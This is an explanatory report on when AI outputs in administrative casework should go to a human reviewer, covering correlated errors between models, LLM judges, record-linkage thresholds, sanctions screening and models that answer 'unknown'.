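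Choosing a model from another company may not make the errors more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). The correlation between the two OpenAI models was 0.44.

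There may be a better guide than the company name to which models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how well pairs of answers compress together, using answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Two answers share structure if a compression program can use one to shorten the other. The researchers shuffled the text to estimate how much of this effect to expect from the answers' length and characters alone, then subtracted that amount.

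Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest, averaging about −0.22, but it held in the same direction on all ten. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers had accounted for structure. Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than similarly capable groups. An office could use the method to shortlist second models before it has any checked cases, but a reduction of that size would still leave most shared errors.

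Different models can also make the same error because the office gives them the same information. If neither model's instructions explain that a landlord's letter can extend an expired agreement, both may wrongly reject the same file, even if different companies made them. Writing separate instructions for each model could help, though it might also produce disagreements caused only by the wording.

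### Does adding more models help?

A larger panel gives more opportunities for one model to dissent. Kohli's nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The paper calls the models "judges", but in this test they did the task themselves and did not assess one another.

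The paper estimates how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 models and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

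All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Because the errors were correlated, unanimity was much weaker evidence that an answer was correct. It was still some evidence, since the majority answer was wrong 37% of the time when at least one model disagreed.

Kohli presents these figures as a failure of panels, but they can also be used to assess disagreement as a referral rule. The majority was wrong on 280 items, and all nine models agreed on only 29 of those. Referring every item with a dissenting vote would have exposed about 90% of the majority's errors, but it would also have sent 68% of the items to a person. By the formula for equally accurate models, an average pair from the same panel would have exposed at least 41% of either model's errors while referring at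 least 27% of the items. Using more models catches more errors but requires more reviews.

The task is an imperfect stand-in for document checks, because people disagree about many of these sentences and the majority label is not always correct. But Kohli found that even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, considers the questions that every model in a panel gets wrong. If their share is β, a system that has to return one of its models' answers cannot have an accuracy above 1 − β. Two panels can have the same pairwise correlations but different values of β, so an office with three models has to count the cases that all three get wrong instead of calculating the number from comparisons of two models at a time.

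The paper's first version, from June 2026, reported that 67 models had all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions. In September a companion page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), corrected the number to zero. Faulty grading, such as a reference answer that no response could match, accounted for 16 of the 17, and a truncated answer accounted for the other. By the page's main count, the corrected tests contain only one question that every model failed, and blinded raters judged that question ambiguous.

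So on these tests at least one of the 67 models was almost always right. An office would still not know which one to believe, and a rule that referred every case in which even one model disagreed would probably refer most of them. The correction also casts some doubt on other measurements of shared error. A wrong answer key makes good models appear to share a mistake, and the better the models are, the larger the proportion of their apparent errors that comes from the key. This could explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models. An office that tests its own pair of models should re-check cases where both contradict the human label before counting them as false agreements.

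### Disagreement compared with a model's own confidence

Disagreement between models reveals half of the better model's errors, and the alternatives are often worse. One is to rely on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but at the Department for Transport these were close to 100% even when the answers were wrong. Another common approach is to ask one model the same question many times and trust an answer it keeps repeating.

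*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested that approach with 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025. Members of a graduate computing course put each question to a model 50 times. In 77% of the results on a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Across all the models and tests, consistency correlated only weakly with accuracy, and the correlation was weaker for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

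Some of the consistency came from the layout of the questions. The models tended to avoid option D regardless of its content, and when Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer on only 35% of the questions. Two models with the same bias would agree for a reason unrelated to the case. Offices that ask models to choose from a list could give each model the options in a different order.

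A second model can reveal mistakes that the first one repeats with confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the answer was according to another model. They compared this measure with the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. On a broad multiple-choice exam, given one wrong answer and one right answer, the improbability measure ranked the wrong one as more suspect 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's uncertainty and 50% for guessing.

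The advantage was not universal: on a set of trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide for some pairs. All seven models were small and old by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But the second model did not have to be much stronger than the first. On the exam, one of the best results came from two models of the same size but from different families.

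*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including translation and question answering. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. The difference was smaller when the model was inconsistent. The study used a Llama model to grade the answers, so the results include its grading errors.

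These findings are compatible with the evidence on shared errors, because disagreement can be a better signal than a model's own confidence and still miss half of the mistakes. Many of the tasks that Hamidieh and colleagues used also make errors easier to detect through disagreement, because they allow many different wrong answers. Two models that both invent a date will usually invent different ones, but if both wrongly answer "yes" to a question, their answers will match.

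Ding ran a small check of how often models from different companies make the same confident mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be a coincidence. The numbers are tiny and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, but the models are fairly recent. The results suggest that a second model's disagreement is a useful trigger for human review, but its agreement is a much weaker reason to accept a case without review.

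### When one model checks another's work

An office can instead show the second model the first model's answer and ask whether it is correct. The second model then acts as an LLM judge, and the office looks for its approval rather than for a match between two separate answers.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect by using one model as a judge and marking other models against its answers. The judge scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It scored stronger models too low because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An office that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one can expect both problems, and some of its referrals will be correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected.

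The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Regulatory Language Processor* (2026) reports a detailed test of a judge on the government's own documents. It describes software that labels regulatory documents so that businesses can search them in one place. There are an estimated 30,000 documents, and a person takes over five minutes to label each. The department wanted a judge to pick out the difficult documents for people to review, because checking every label would have cancelled most of the savings.

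The team began in 2024 and used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that it could run inside the department's secure systems. Two contractors labelled documents without seeing each other's labels or the model's. An archivist from the National Archives and the same Llama model then each marked the labels in all three sets as correct or incorrect. People had labelled 604 of the 829 documents in the trial.

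| Type of label | Archivist: contractor 1 correct | Archivist: contractor 2 correct | Archivist: Llama correct | Llama as judge: Llama correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 99% | 91% | 45% | 95% |
| Date valid | 73% | 20% | 74% | 96% |
| Description | 58% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Document type | 100% | 100% | 35% | 99% |
| Geographical coverage | 99% | 100% | 85% | 98% |
| Regulatory topics | 86% | 21% | 82% | 89% |
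| Sector | 99% | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| Status | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The judge failed most clearly on document type. The archivist found 35% of the model's labels correct, but the judge accepted 99%. So out of every 100 labels, about 65 were wrong and the judge rejected one. Even if that one was a real error, the judge caught fewer than 2% of the errors.

The department warns about a model "marking your own homework" and sensibly recommends a different model as judge. But bias towards its own labels cannot fully explain the judge's high acceptance rate, because it accepted people's labels just as readily. It accepted 99% of the second contractor's regulatory topics and all of that contractor's validity dates, while the archivist accepted 21% of the topics and 20% of the dates. This small model seems to have approved almost any plausible label, and a different model with the same weakness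 would not help much.

The instructions were also at fault. The department wanted each document classed as guidance, a standard or a code of conduct, but the description did not list these options, and the model invented its own types. After the team added the list, 70% of the labels in a sample were correct. A judge with the same vague description had little basis for objecting to an invented type. A second model labelling the documents separately might have invented different types, and that disagreement would have exposed the problem.

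Some of the gap reflects the archivist's high standards. For a document about oil storage, the archivist rejected "businesses" as the audience and accepted "companies storing oil". The broader label might still help someone searching a database, and the department judged success by whether imperfect labels were better than none.

The archivist's marks do not support the department's conclusion that the model differs from people no more than people differ from each other. The department based this on a test that found no significant difference between any two of the three labellers (two contractors and the model) on any type of label. But the table behind the test does not match the marks. It puts the difference between the first contractor and the model at zero on document type and about two percentage points on audience, while the marks put it at 65 and 54 points. By those marks, the model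 did at least as well as one of the contractors on five of the eight types of label, somewhat worse than both on geographical coverage, and much worse on audience and document type.

Llama 3.2 3B is much weaker than current models, so the trial is poor evidence about what a strong judge could do. The Department for Business and Trade runs both its judge and random checks by people on every batch, and does not recommend replacing the checks with the judge. It hopes to find a stricter judge, and accepts that this would send reviewers more labels that turn out to be correct.

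## What if the model and a rule-based match disagree?

Software that compares names, dates and reference numbers by fixed rules can check a model's output in place of a second model, and many offices already have it. It cannot interpret a landlord's letter, but it was not trained on the same text as the model, so the two may make errors on different cases. Decades before LLMs existed, statisticians had worked out when a rule-based match should go to a person.

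### Two thresholds and a middle zone

Record linkage means deciding whether two records describe the same person or business. In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, set out a method for doing it by computer. The software compares two records field by field and notes the pattern of agreements and disagreements, γ (gamma). It then calculates

R = P(γ | M) ÷ P(γ | U)

which is the probability of that pattern among true matches (M) divided by its probability among non-matches (U). If R is above an upper threshold, the software links the records. If R is below a lower threshold, it keeps them apart. Pairs in between are "possible links" and go to a clerk, a step known as clerical review.

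Suppose the housing-allowance office checks whether each applicant already has a record from an earlier claim. It compares three fields, using these invented figures:

| Field | Agrees in true matches | Agrees in non-matches | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.0505 |
| Year of birth | 98% | 2% | 49 | 0.0204 |
| Postcode | 80% | 1% | 80 | 0.202 |

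The software multiplies one ratio per field to get R. If all three fields agree, R is 95 × 49 × 80, or about 372,000. If only the postcode differs, perhaps because the applicant has moved, R is about 940. If only the year of birth differs, R is about 155, and if only the surname agrees, it is 0.39. With thresholds of 10 and 10,000, the software links the records in the first case, keeps them separate in the last, and sends the other two cases to a clerk.

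Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any fixed limits on the two kinds of error, no other rule using the same comparisons sends fewer pairs to the clerk than theirs. The proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate, and multiplying the ratios assumes that chance agreements in different fields are unrelated. A father and son at the same address violate the second assumption because they share both a surname and a postcode as members of the same family.

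The US Census Bureau's search for duplicates in its farm-census mailing lists suggests how much clerical work the method can save. Winkler, in *Matching and Record Linkage*, compares the improvised rules of 1987 with the Fellegi–Sunter software of 1992, scaling both to six million records. The improvised rules marked 6.6% of records as duplicates and sent 28.9% to clerks, who found another 7.5% in 14,000 hours of work. The newer software marked 12.8% and sent 19.7% to clerks, who found another 8.1% in 6,500 hours. About 41% of the records sent to clerks were duplicates in 1992, up from 26% in 1987. The thresholds don't account for all of the improvement, because the newer software also handled typing errors better.

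A reviewer needs more information than the rule used. If her screen shows only the three fields that the rule compared, she can do little except guess. *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review* (Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers seem to judge a pair against a mental picture of what a match looks like, and that the choice of identifying details they can see matters more than the variety of patterns among the pairs.

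### Adding the model's answer

The model's answer can enter this calculation as one more comparison. Suppose the rules put the probability that two records match at 0.60. The model recognises 90% of true matches and 95% of non-matches. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a match after each possible answer:

after "no match": (0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.14

after "match": (0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.54 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.96

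If the office accepts a match above 0.95 and rejects one below 0.05, a "match" answer settles the case and a "no match" answer sends it to a person. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the software would link 560, 20 of them wrongly, and send a reviewer the other 440, including 60 true matches.

A "no match" from the model could settle the case only if the rules had given a match probability below about a third. If they had given 0.97, a "no match" would lower it to 0.77, so a pair that the rules alone would have accepted would go to a reviewer. This trigger is more discriminating than "refer every disagreement" because it accounts for the strength of the rule's evidence and the model's reliability.

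It is also sensitive to figures that the office may not know well. If the model recognises 90% of non-matches instead of 95%, a "match" answer gives only 0.93, and all 1,000 pairs go to a reviewer. *On Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhancing Entity Resolution* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of update and estimates a model's reliability from 100 labelled pairs in each subject area. With a sample that small, a model measured at 90% could easily have a true rate of 84% or 96%.

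The update also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the rule's score. If the rules gave 0.60 because two names look alike, and the model outputs "match" for the same reason, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. An office can reduce the problem by giving the model information the rules did not use, such as the letters in the file.

### Rules first, with the model for the leftovers

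The cheapest approach is to apply the rules first and pass only the cases they can't settle to a model. Survey Assist, a UK tool for coding survey answers, starts with a direct lookup. Meta also applies rules first when it classifies stored data for privacy controls. A field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs protection, or a time limit for keeping a temporary copy of data, which does not. Fixed rules decide about 85% of Meta's cases within milliseconds, and an LLM handles the other 15% at roughly 400 times the computing cost.

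In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the US Federal Reserve tested a similar order for sanctions screening, in which banks compare customers and payments with lists of people and companies they must not deal with. Banks usually rely on fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of letters are. The researchers took 260 organization names and 429 addresses from the US sanctions list and paired each with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a harmless variation and a deceptively similar alternative, such as "Mellot Insurance Corp." for "Mellat Insurance Company."

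On average, four LLMs from 2024 and 2025 produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. Smaller models from the same companies found as many matches and cut false positives by 80%.

The researchers then built a cascade that accepts exact matches immediately, rejects pairs with a fuzzy score below 45, accepts those above 98, and asks a model about the rest. This took 45% less time than asking the model about every pair, with almost identical accuracy. The two bounds recreate Fellegi and Sunter's middle zone, but a model reviews those pairs instead of a clerk. The model's own scores would flag few cases for a clerk, because they cluster near 0 and 100.

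These results probably overstate how well the cascade performs. Half of the test pairs were easy by design, and the researchers chose the bounds using their own test results. GPT-4o helped write the difficult variations, so they may resemble ones that other LLMs handle well. The test also left out personal names and used only countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, whereas many entries on the US list come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi.

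When the rules run first, their high-confidence mistakes never reach the model, which matters for personal names. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and different national identity numbers, yet a rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98. A cascade that accepts exact name matches would merge the two men before a model saw their records. Meta guards against such errors by checking a sample of its live decisions every night.

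An office with a modest caseload may not need to save time in this way. The LLMs in the Federal Reserve test took just under half a second per pair, while the fuzzy methods processed all 400 pairs in a timing test in seven milliseconds. That difference matters for payments, but a benefits office could make 1,000 comparisons with an LLM in under eight minutes.

### How OpenSanctions handles a possible duplicate

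OpenSanctions maintains a public database of sanctioned people and companies, as well as politicians and others whom banks have to watch. The same person often appears on several source lists, so someone has to decide which records to merge. In 2021, its staff made 34,600 such decisions by hand in eight weeks, according to OpenSanctions' *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021). About nine in ten of the proposed pairs were true matches.

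OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes an experimental replacement for part of that work. A conventional name matcher still proposes the pairs, and two LLM systems then assess each one. The first acts as an analyst and decides whether it is a match. The second acts as a senior reviewer and looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If they disagree, the pair goes to a person. The LLMs' instructions vary with the type of list. Those for terrorist groups, for example, include a warning against merging the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA.

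In one case, two records of Chinese politicians had matching names, birth months and ethnicity, so the analyst model proposed a merge. The senior model flagged the merge because one record listed the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other listed Gansu's. Each province elects its own delegates, so the difference was unlikely to be a typing error, and the pair went to a person.

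Another pair consisted of two Austrian records, one for a substitute member of the Schlins municipal council and one for a substitute member of the Schruns council. The job titles were identical apart from the village, both records came from the same source, and the similarity score was 0.97. The LLM correctly rejected the match, since Schlins and Schruns are different places.

OpenSanctions argues that matching on structured fields alone would have caught neither error. That seems too strong for the Austrian pair, which scored high because the software compared two long strings that differ by only a few letters. A rule that separated the village from the job title and looked the village up in a list of municipalities would reject the match every time. The LLM's advantage is that nobody had to foresee the problem and write that rule.

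The two cases also differ in whether the disagreement triggers a referral. The Chinese pair went to a person because two models disagreed. In the Austrian case, a model contradicted a very high rule-based score, but the published design does not refer a pair to a person for that reason. The score only determines whether the pair goes to the models, and if both reject it, the rejection stands.

This is a reasonable way to remove the rule's false matches, but true matches that the name matcher fails to propose never reach either model. Both models may also reject a true match for the same bad reason. OpenSanctions has seen LLMs rule out a defence minister later becoming prime minister because the jobs are "very different". The two roles may not be fully independent either, since the senior reviewer's task is to criticise a proposed decision, much as an LLM judge would.

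OpenSanctions is stricter when a model adds facts than when it compares them. Its *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* reports that an LLM invented a date and place of birth that were not in the source text. People therefore review everything that LLMs extract for the database.

### Both methods on every case

Running the rule and the model on every case exposes any error that only one of them makes. *The Code Says 999999*, Webb's chapter in the book that also describes the Federal Survey Concept Mapper, applies this idea to industry codes. In its example, a business owner enters the code 999999 and the description "I fix toilets and sinks in people's houses". A lookup shows that something is wrong with the code, and a model can suggest 238220, the code for plumbing contractors.

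A lookup can't catch a code that is valid but wrong. If a restaurant has the code for a hospital, the record passes every format check, and only comparing the code with the description reveals the mistake. The description can also be too vague to identify a single code. "I do construction work" fits half a dozen codes, so Webb recommends asking two models and treating their disagreement as a sign that the description is ambiguous.

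Webb's planning example has 200,000 records, a quarter of them with the wrong code. Suppose a model disagrees with nearly all of the 50,000 wrong codes and, by mistake, with 5% of the 150,000 correct ones. That makes about 57,500 disagreements, which would take about 1,900 hours to review at two minutes each. Most would be errors in the records, which the model would usually have corrected already. Webb would accept the high-confidence corrections automatically and send the rest to a person, but an LLM's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right. It may be safer to accept a correction when two models independently propose the same code and the old code is invalid, because an invalid code is no evidence against the correction.

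### When the model writes the rules

A model can also propose rules that then run without it. mySociety, a UK charity that runs websites about Parliament, tried this on early day motions, which MPs use much like petitions. As mySociety's *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* explains, an OpenAI model labelled 2,000 motions by topic. Software compared the labels for half of them with the output of a set of text-matching rules. Where they differed, the LLM wrote a new rule or repaired an old one, and this repeated until no differences were left. The process produced 1,500 text patterns for eight topics.

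On the other 1,000 motions, the rules assigned 230 labels correctly, missed 73 and added 41 that did not belong. They therefore found about 76% of the labels, and 85% of the labels they assigned were correct. Both figures count a label as correct if it matched the LLM's. Disagreement between a model and rules derived from it can therefore show where the rules fail to reproduce the model's labels, but not where those labels are wrong. If the LLM had misunderstood a topic, the rules would have reproduced the misunderstanding, and the comparison would have counted it as a success.

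mySociety's staff reviewed the mismatches, though the post does not describe anyone approving individual rules, and few people would read 1,500 text patterns with much attention. Meta has a more demanding process. It tests each proposed rule on labels that people have reviewed, then runs it in "shadow mode", where the rule processes live cases without affecting them. A person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data. In one case, a broad rule increased the share of cases decided automatically but missed more items in a sensitive category, and the team narrowed it before it took effect.

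Once a rule is in use, its decisions are no longer compared with the model's, because the model doesn't receive the cases that the rule decides. If the data later change, the rule may start making errors, and no disagreement with the model will reveal them. An office that uses model-written rules should keep sending a person a sample of the cases those rules decide.

### Do rules and models really fail differently?

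Smith and colleagues compared OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher with several LLMs on samples from 755,540 pairs of records, mostly labelled by the organization's analysts. Strictly speaking, the matcher is a small statistical model with 18 fixed inputs, such as name similarity and matching dates. They conclude that the two fail in complementary ways: the rules match too many pairs, while the LLMs miss matches between different scripts or give too much weight to small differences in dates.

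The totals support this only for some models:

| Method | Wrongly matched (share of all pairs) | Wrongly kept apart (share of all pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 14.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 6.1% |

Claude 3 Haiku, an older and cheaper model, has almost the same pattern of errors as the rules. These patterns also depend on settings. The matcher accepted any pair with a score above 0.15, because OpenSanctions would rather check extra pairs than lose a true match. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches and more missed matches. The LLMs had instructions to answer "match" unless they found a conflict, and different wording might have changed their errors too.

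The published totals do not show whether two methods fail on the same pairs, but they do limit how many errors the methods could share. The rules missed so few true matches that they must have caught at least 5.7 of the 6.1 percentage points that Claude Opus 4.5 missed. However, the rules accepted many more false matches than GPT-4o did, and these could include all of GPT-4o's. In that case, disagreement would reveal only the true matches that GPT-4o missed, between about 19% and 44% of its errors. A matcher that misses few true matches but accepts many false ones is therefore an excellent check on a model that rejects too much, but may be almost useless for checking one that accepts too much.

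Reviewers would also spend most of their time on the rules' mistakes. If every disagreement between GPT-4o and the rules went to a person, reviewers would see 13% to 16% of the pairs, and the model would be right in at least nine out of ten of those. For an office that already trusts the model, that is a lot of work for each model error found. These figures come from one kind of data, and a third of the pairs matched automatically because related records did. Those pairs make every method look better than it would on the harder ones.

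Fixed rules can also help by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model decides that record A matches B and B matches C, but that A does not match C, at least one answer must be wrong. *Learning from unknown-unknowns* (Okayama, Ito and Morishima, 2026) uses such contradictions to find errors that LLMs make with confidence. The check needs no second model or answer key, but it cannot tell which of the three answers is wrong, and it misses errors that produce no contradiction.

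### Which should prevail when no reviewer is available?

Fellegi and Sunter allowed for an office without clerks. Such an office can accept higher error rates until the middle zone is empty, which leaves a single threshold. Every pair that a clerk would have examined then gets an automatic answer, so they did not mean this as a way to avoid hard cases.

Where that threshold belongs depends on how much harm each error does. If a false match does harm F and a missed match does harm M, treating a pair as a match does less harm on average whenever the probability of a match is above F ÷ (F + M). In the earlier example, the rules leaned towards a match, the model answered "no match", and the probability was 0.14. A bank may consider it 20 times worse to pay a sanctioned company than to delay an innocent one. Its threshold is then 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05, so it should follow the rules and stop the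 payment. A benefits office may consider it 20 times worse to attach a stranger's income to a claim than to leave a duplicate record. Its threshold is then about 0.95, so on the same evidence it should follow the model and keep the records apart.

The reliability of a general policy of siding with the model would also depend on the model. Based on the totals from the sanctions data, when the rules found a match and the model did not, GPT-4o was right at least 95% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.5 was right only about 70% of the time. The type of rule matters just as much. If two records contain different national identity numbers and the office has verified both, a model's output that the names and careers fit should not override them. A name-similarity score should carry much less weight than verified identity numbers.

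Some disagreements can wait. Allen and Hatfield point out that payments require screening in near real time, while opening an account can take longer. A benefits office can often leave two records separate until a reviewer is back, as long as the software keeps the pair in her queue and does not record it as settled.

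## What should happen when the model answers "unknown"?

Disagreement can trigger a referral only when there are two answers to compare, but a single model can trigger one by declining to choose, if the office has given it a way to decline. A record may show this unknown output as "unknown", "uncodable" or NULL (a marker for an empty field). The right next step depends on why the model has no answer, which can't be determined from these labels alone.

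### Four causes and their remedies

In the housing-allowance office, four different problems could leave the question about a current tenancy agreement without a usable answer:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The file lacks information | The scan cuts off the page with the end date | Ask the applicant for that page |
| No category fits | The applicant lives on a houseboat and has a mooring licence | Revise the categories |
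| The model lacks the knowledge | The agreement is valid only under an old law on inherited tenancies | Refer the file to an expert |
| The output is malformed | The software expects one word and receives half a sentence | Run the model again, then refer the file |

A malformed output leaves the software without a usable answer, though it isn't strictly an "unknown", since the model may have reached an answer and written it badly.

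The right remedy depends on why the model answered "unknown". Asking the applicant for a page won't help if the page is already in the file and the model couldn't interpret it, and an expert can't supply an end date that appears nowhere. One way to tell the causes apart is to give the same file to an experienced caseworker. If she can answer from it, the model lacked the knowledge. If she would have to write to the applicant, the information is missing. If she understands the applicant's housing but no option on the list fits it, the list is incomplete. Checking every file this way would defeat the purpose of using the model, but checking a few dozen would show which problem is common. The houseboat applicant can't wait for a new list, so a person has to decide that case.

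Software can detect malformed output by itself, and a rerun often fixes it. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, allows up to 30 retries after a technical failure, and a person then looks at any question that failed every time. An office would want a much lower limit, but it needs one because some documents may fail on every attempt.

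If the office reran the model after a valid "unknown" until it got a "yes" or "no", it would replace a useful signal with a guess.

### Giving the model a way to decline

The model's instructions have to explain when to answer "unknown", and the list of allowed answers has to include it. If the software accepts only "yes" and "no", it will reject "unknown" as malformed, even when the instructions call for it. If the instructions never mention "unknown", the model's default behavior will determine when it gives that answer.

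*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes instructions, written for logic puzzles, that tell the model to answer "I don't know" if it isn't confident, if the problem seems too complex or contradictory, or if it can't find a clear answer within a length limit. The instructions are clear about when to decline, but they give different problems the same label. An office could allow separate answers for "information missing", "no category fits" and "cannot decide", and send each to a different queue. The model may choose the wrong answer, so a misdirected case should cause the applicant no more than a short delay.

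If the model can't answer "unknown", it has to guess when a file is unclear, and its guess looks the same in the record as a well-founded answer. Suppose 100 files have an illegible end date, and both of the office's models must answer "yes" or "no". If each guesses at random, they will agree on about 50 of the files, and no trigger will fire for those. If both tend to answer "yes" when in doubt, say 80% of the time, they will agree on about 68, even if their guesses are otherwise unrelated. Checking for disagreement therefore catches only some of the files on which the models guessed.

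### "Uncodable" at the Office for National Statistics

*ClassifAI*, from the Data Science Campus of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes an experimental tool that assigns industry codes to people's descriptions of their work. A small language model first compares the survey response with a list of activities and produces a shortlist of codes. Google's Gemini-Pro then receives the response and the shortlist, and picks the best code. If it can't choose one with confidence, it is instructed to return "uncodable" and suggest a follow-up question.

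The output has separate fields for whether the response is codable, the code, the follow-up question, the candidates with their estimated likelihoods, and the reasoning. This makes some mistakes easy to detect, such as a record marked "not codable" that also contains a code.

"Uncodable" can still mean either that the response was too vague or that the first step left the right code off the shortlist. In the second case, asking the respondent a follow-up question would not help, because the response was clear and the search failed. A clerk who can see the shortlist might notice this. The ONS also tried giving the model the full index or no index, but both worked less well with the model it was using.

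The ONS tested the tool on thousands of responses from October 2023 to March 2024 that clerks had already processed. The tool's agreement with the clerks was a "marginal improvement" on that of logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, for both broad and detailed codes, but the ONS gives no figures. The result covers only responses that the clerks were able to code, so it doesn't show whether the tool declined when it should have. An office would need to know this before using "uncodable" as a trigger for human review. The ONS Data Science Campus had not evaluated the follow-up questions either.

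Follow-up questions are still sensible, particularly if the respondent is there to answer them. The Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist*, which builds on ClassifAI, asks them during the survey so that a vague answer such as "School" can become "Primary School", which is specific enough for an industry code. The tool in *SOCbot* does the same for job titles, asking about tasks, industry or qualifications. If hundreds of people need the same follow-up question, the original question is probably badly worded, and rewriting it would help everyone.

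### The field that should have been empty

In its general instructions, the Department for Business and Trade told its document-labelling model to return NULL for any field it could not answer and not to give false information. But when a document did not name its publisher, the model had what the department calls an "extreme bias" towards entering "Department for Trade", the example in its instructions. The department does not report how often this happened.

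The problem was easier to see with earlier versions of the instructions. Their examples apparently came from Pokémon, and the model labelled regulatory documents with the publisher "Kanto Science Department" and the type "ghost/poison", which no one would mistake for real labels. "Department for Trade" was more dangerous because it was plausible, so an office that needs examples in its instructions might do well to choose absurd ones.

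The department removed most of the examples and kept the structure and a direct instruction not to include anything false. It reports that this reduced the problem but gives no before-and-after figures. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because the specific task was to fill the fields provided, and only the general instructions allowed the model to leave one empty. A current model would probably follow the instruction more reliably than the department's small Llama model did. For about 27,000 documents, the department doesn't need to ask the model who published them, because the government's website already records it.

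Automatic formatting repairs can corrupt even a correct NULL. The department asked for output in JSON, a standard text format for data, and wrote repairs for four recurring faults. It counts a null without quotation marks as a fault, but in standard JSON an unquoted null is correct and means an empty value. A null in quotation marks is ordinary text, so if the repair adds them, a later search for empty fields will miss those records.

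### How often current models guess

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis asks them 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law and health, and gives them no tools for looking up the answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that it gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

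Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

An office would care more about how many of the answers it receives are wrong and how many questions come back unanswered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the other figures, it allows an estimate for four models:

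| Model and effort setting | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

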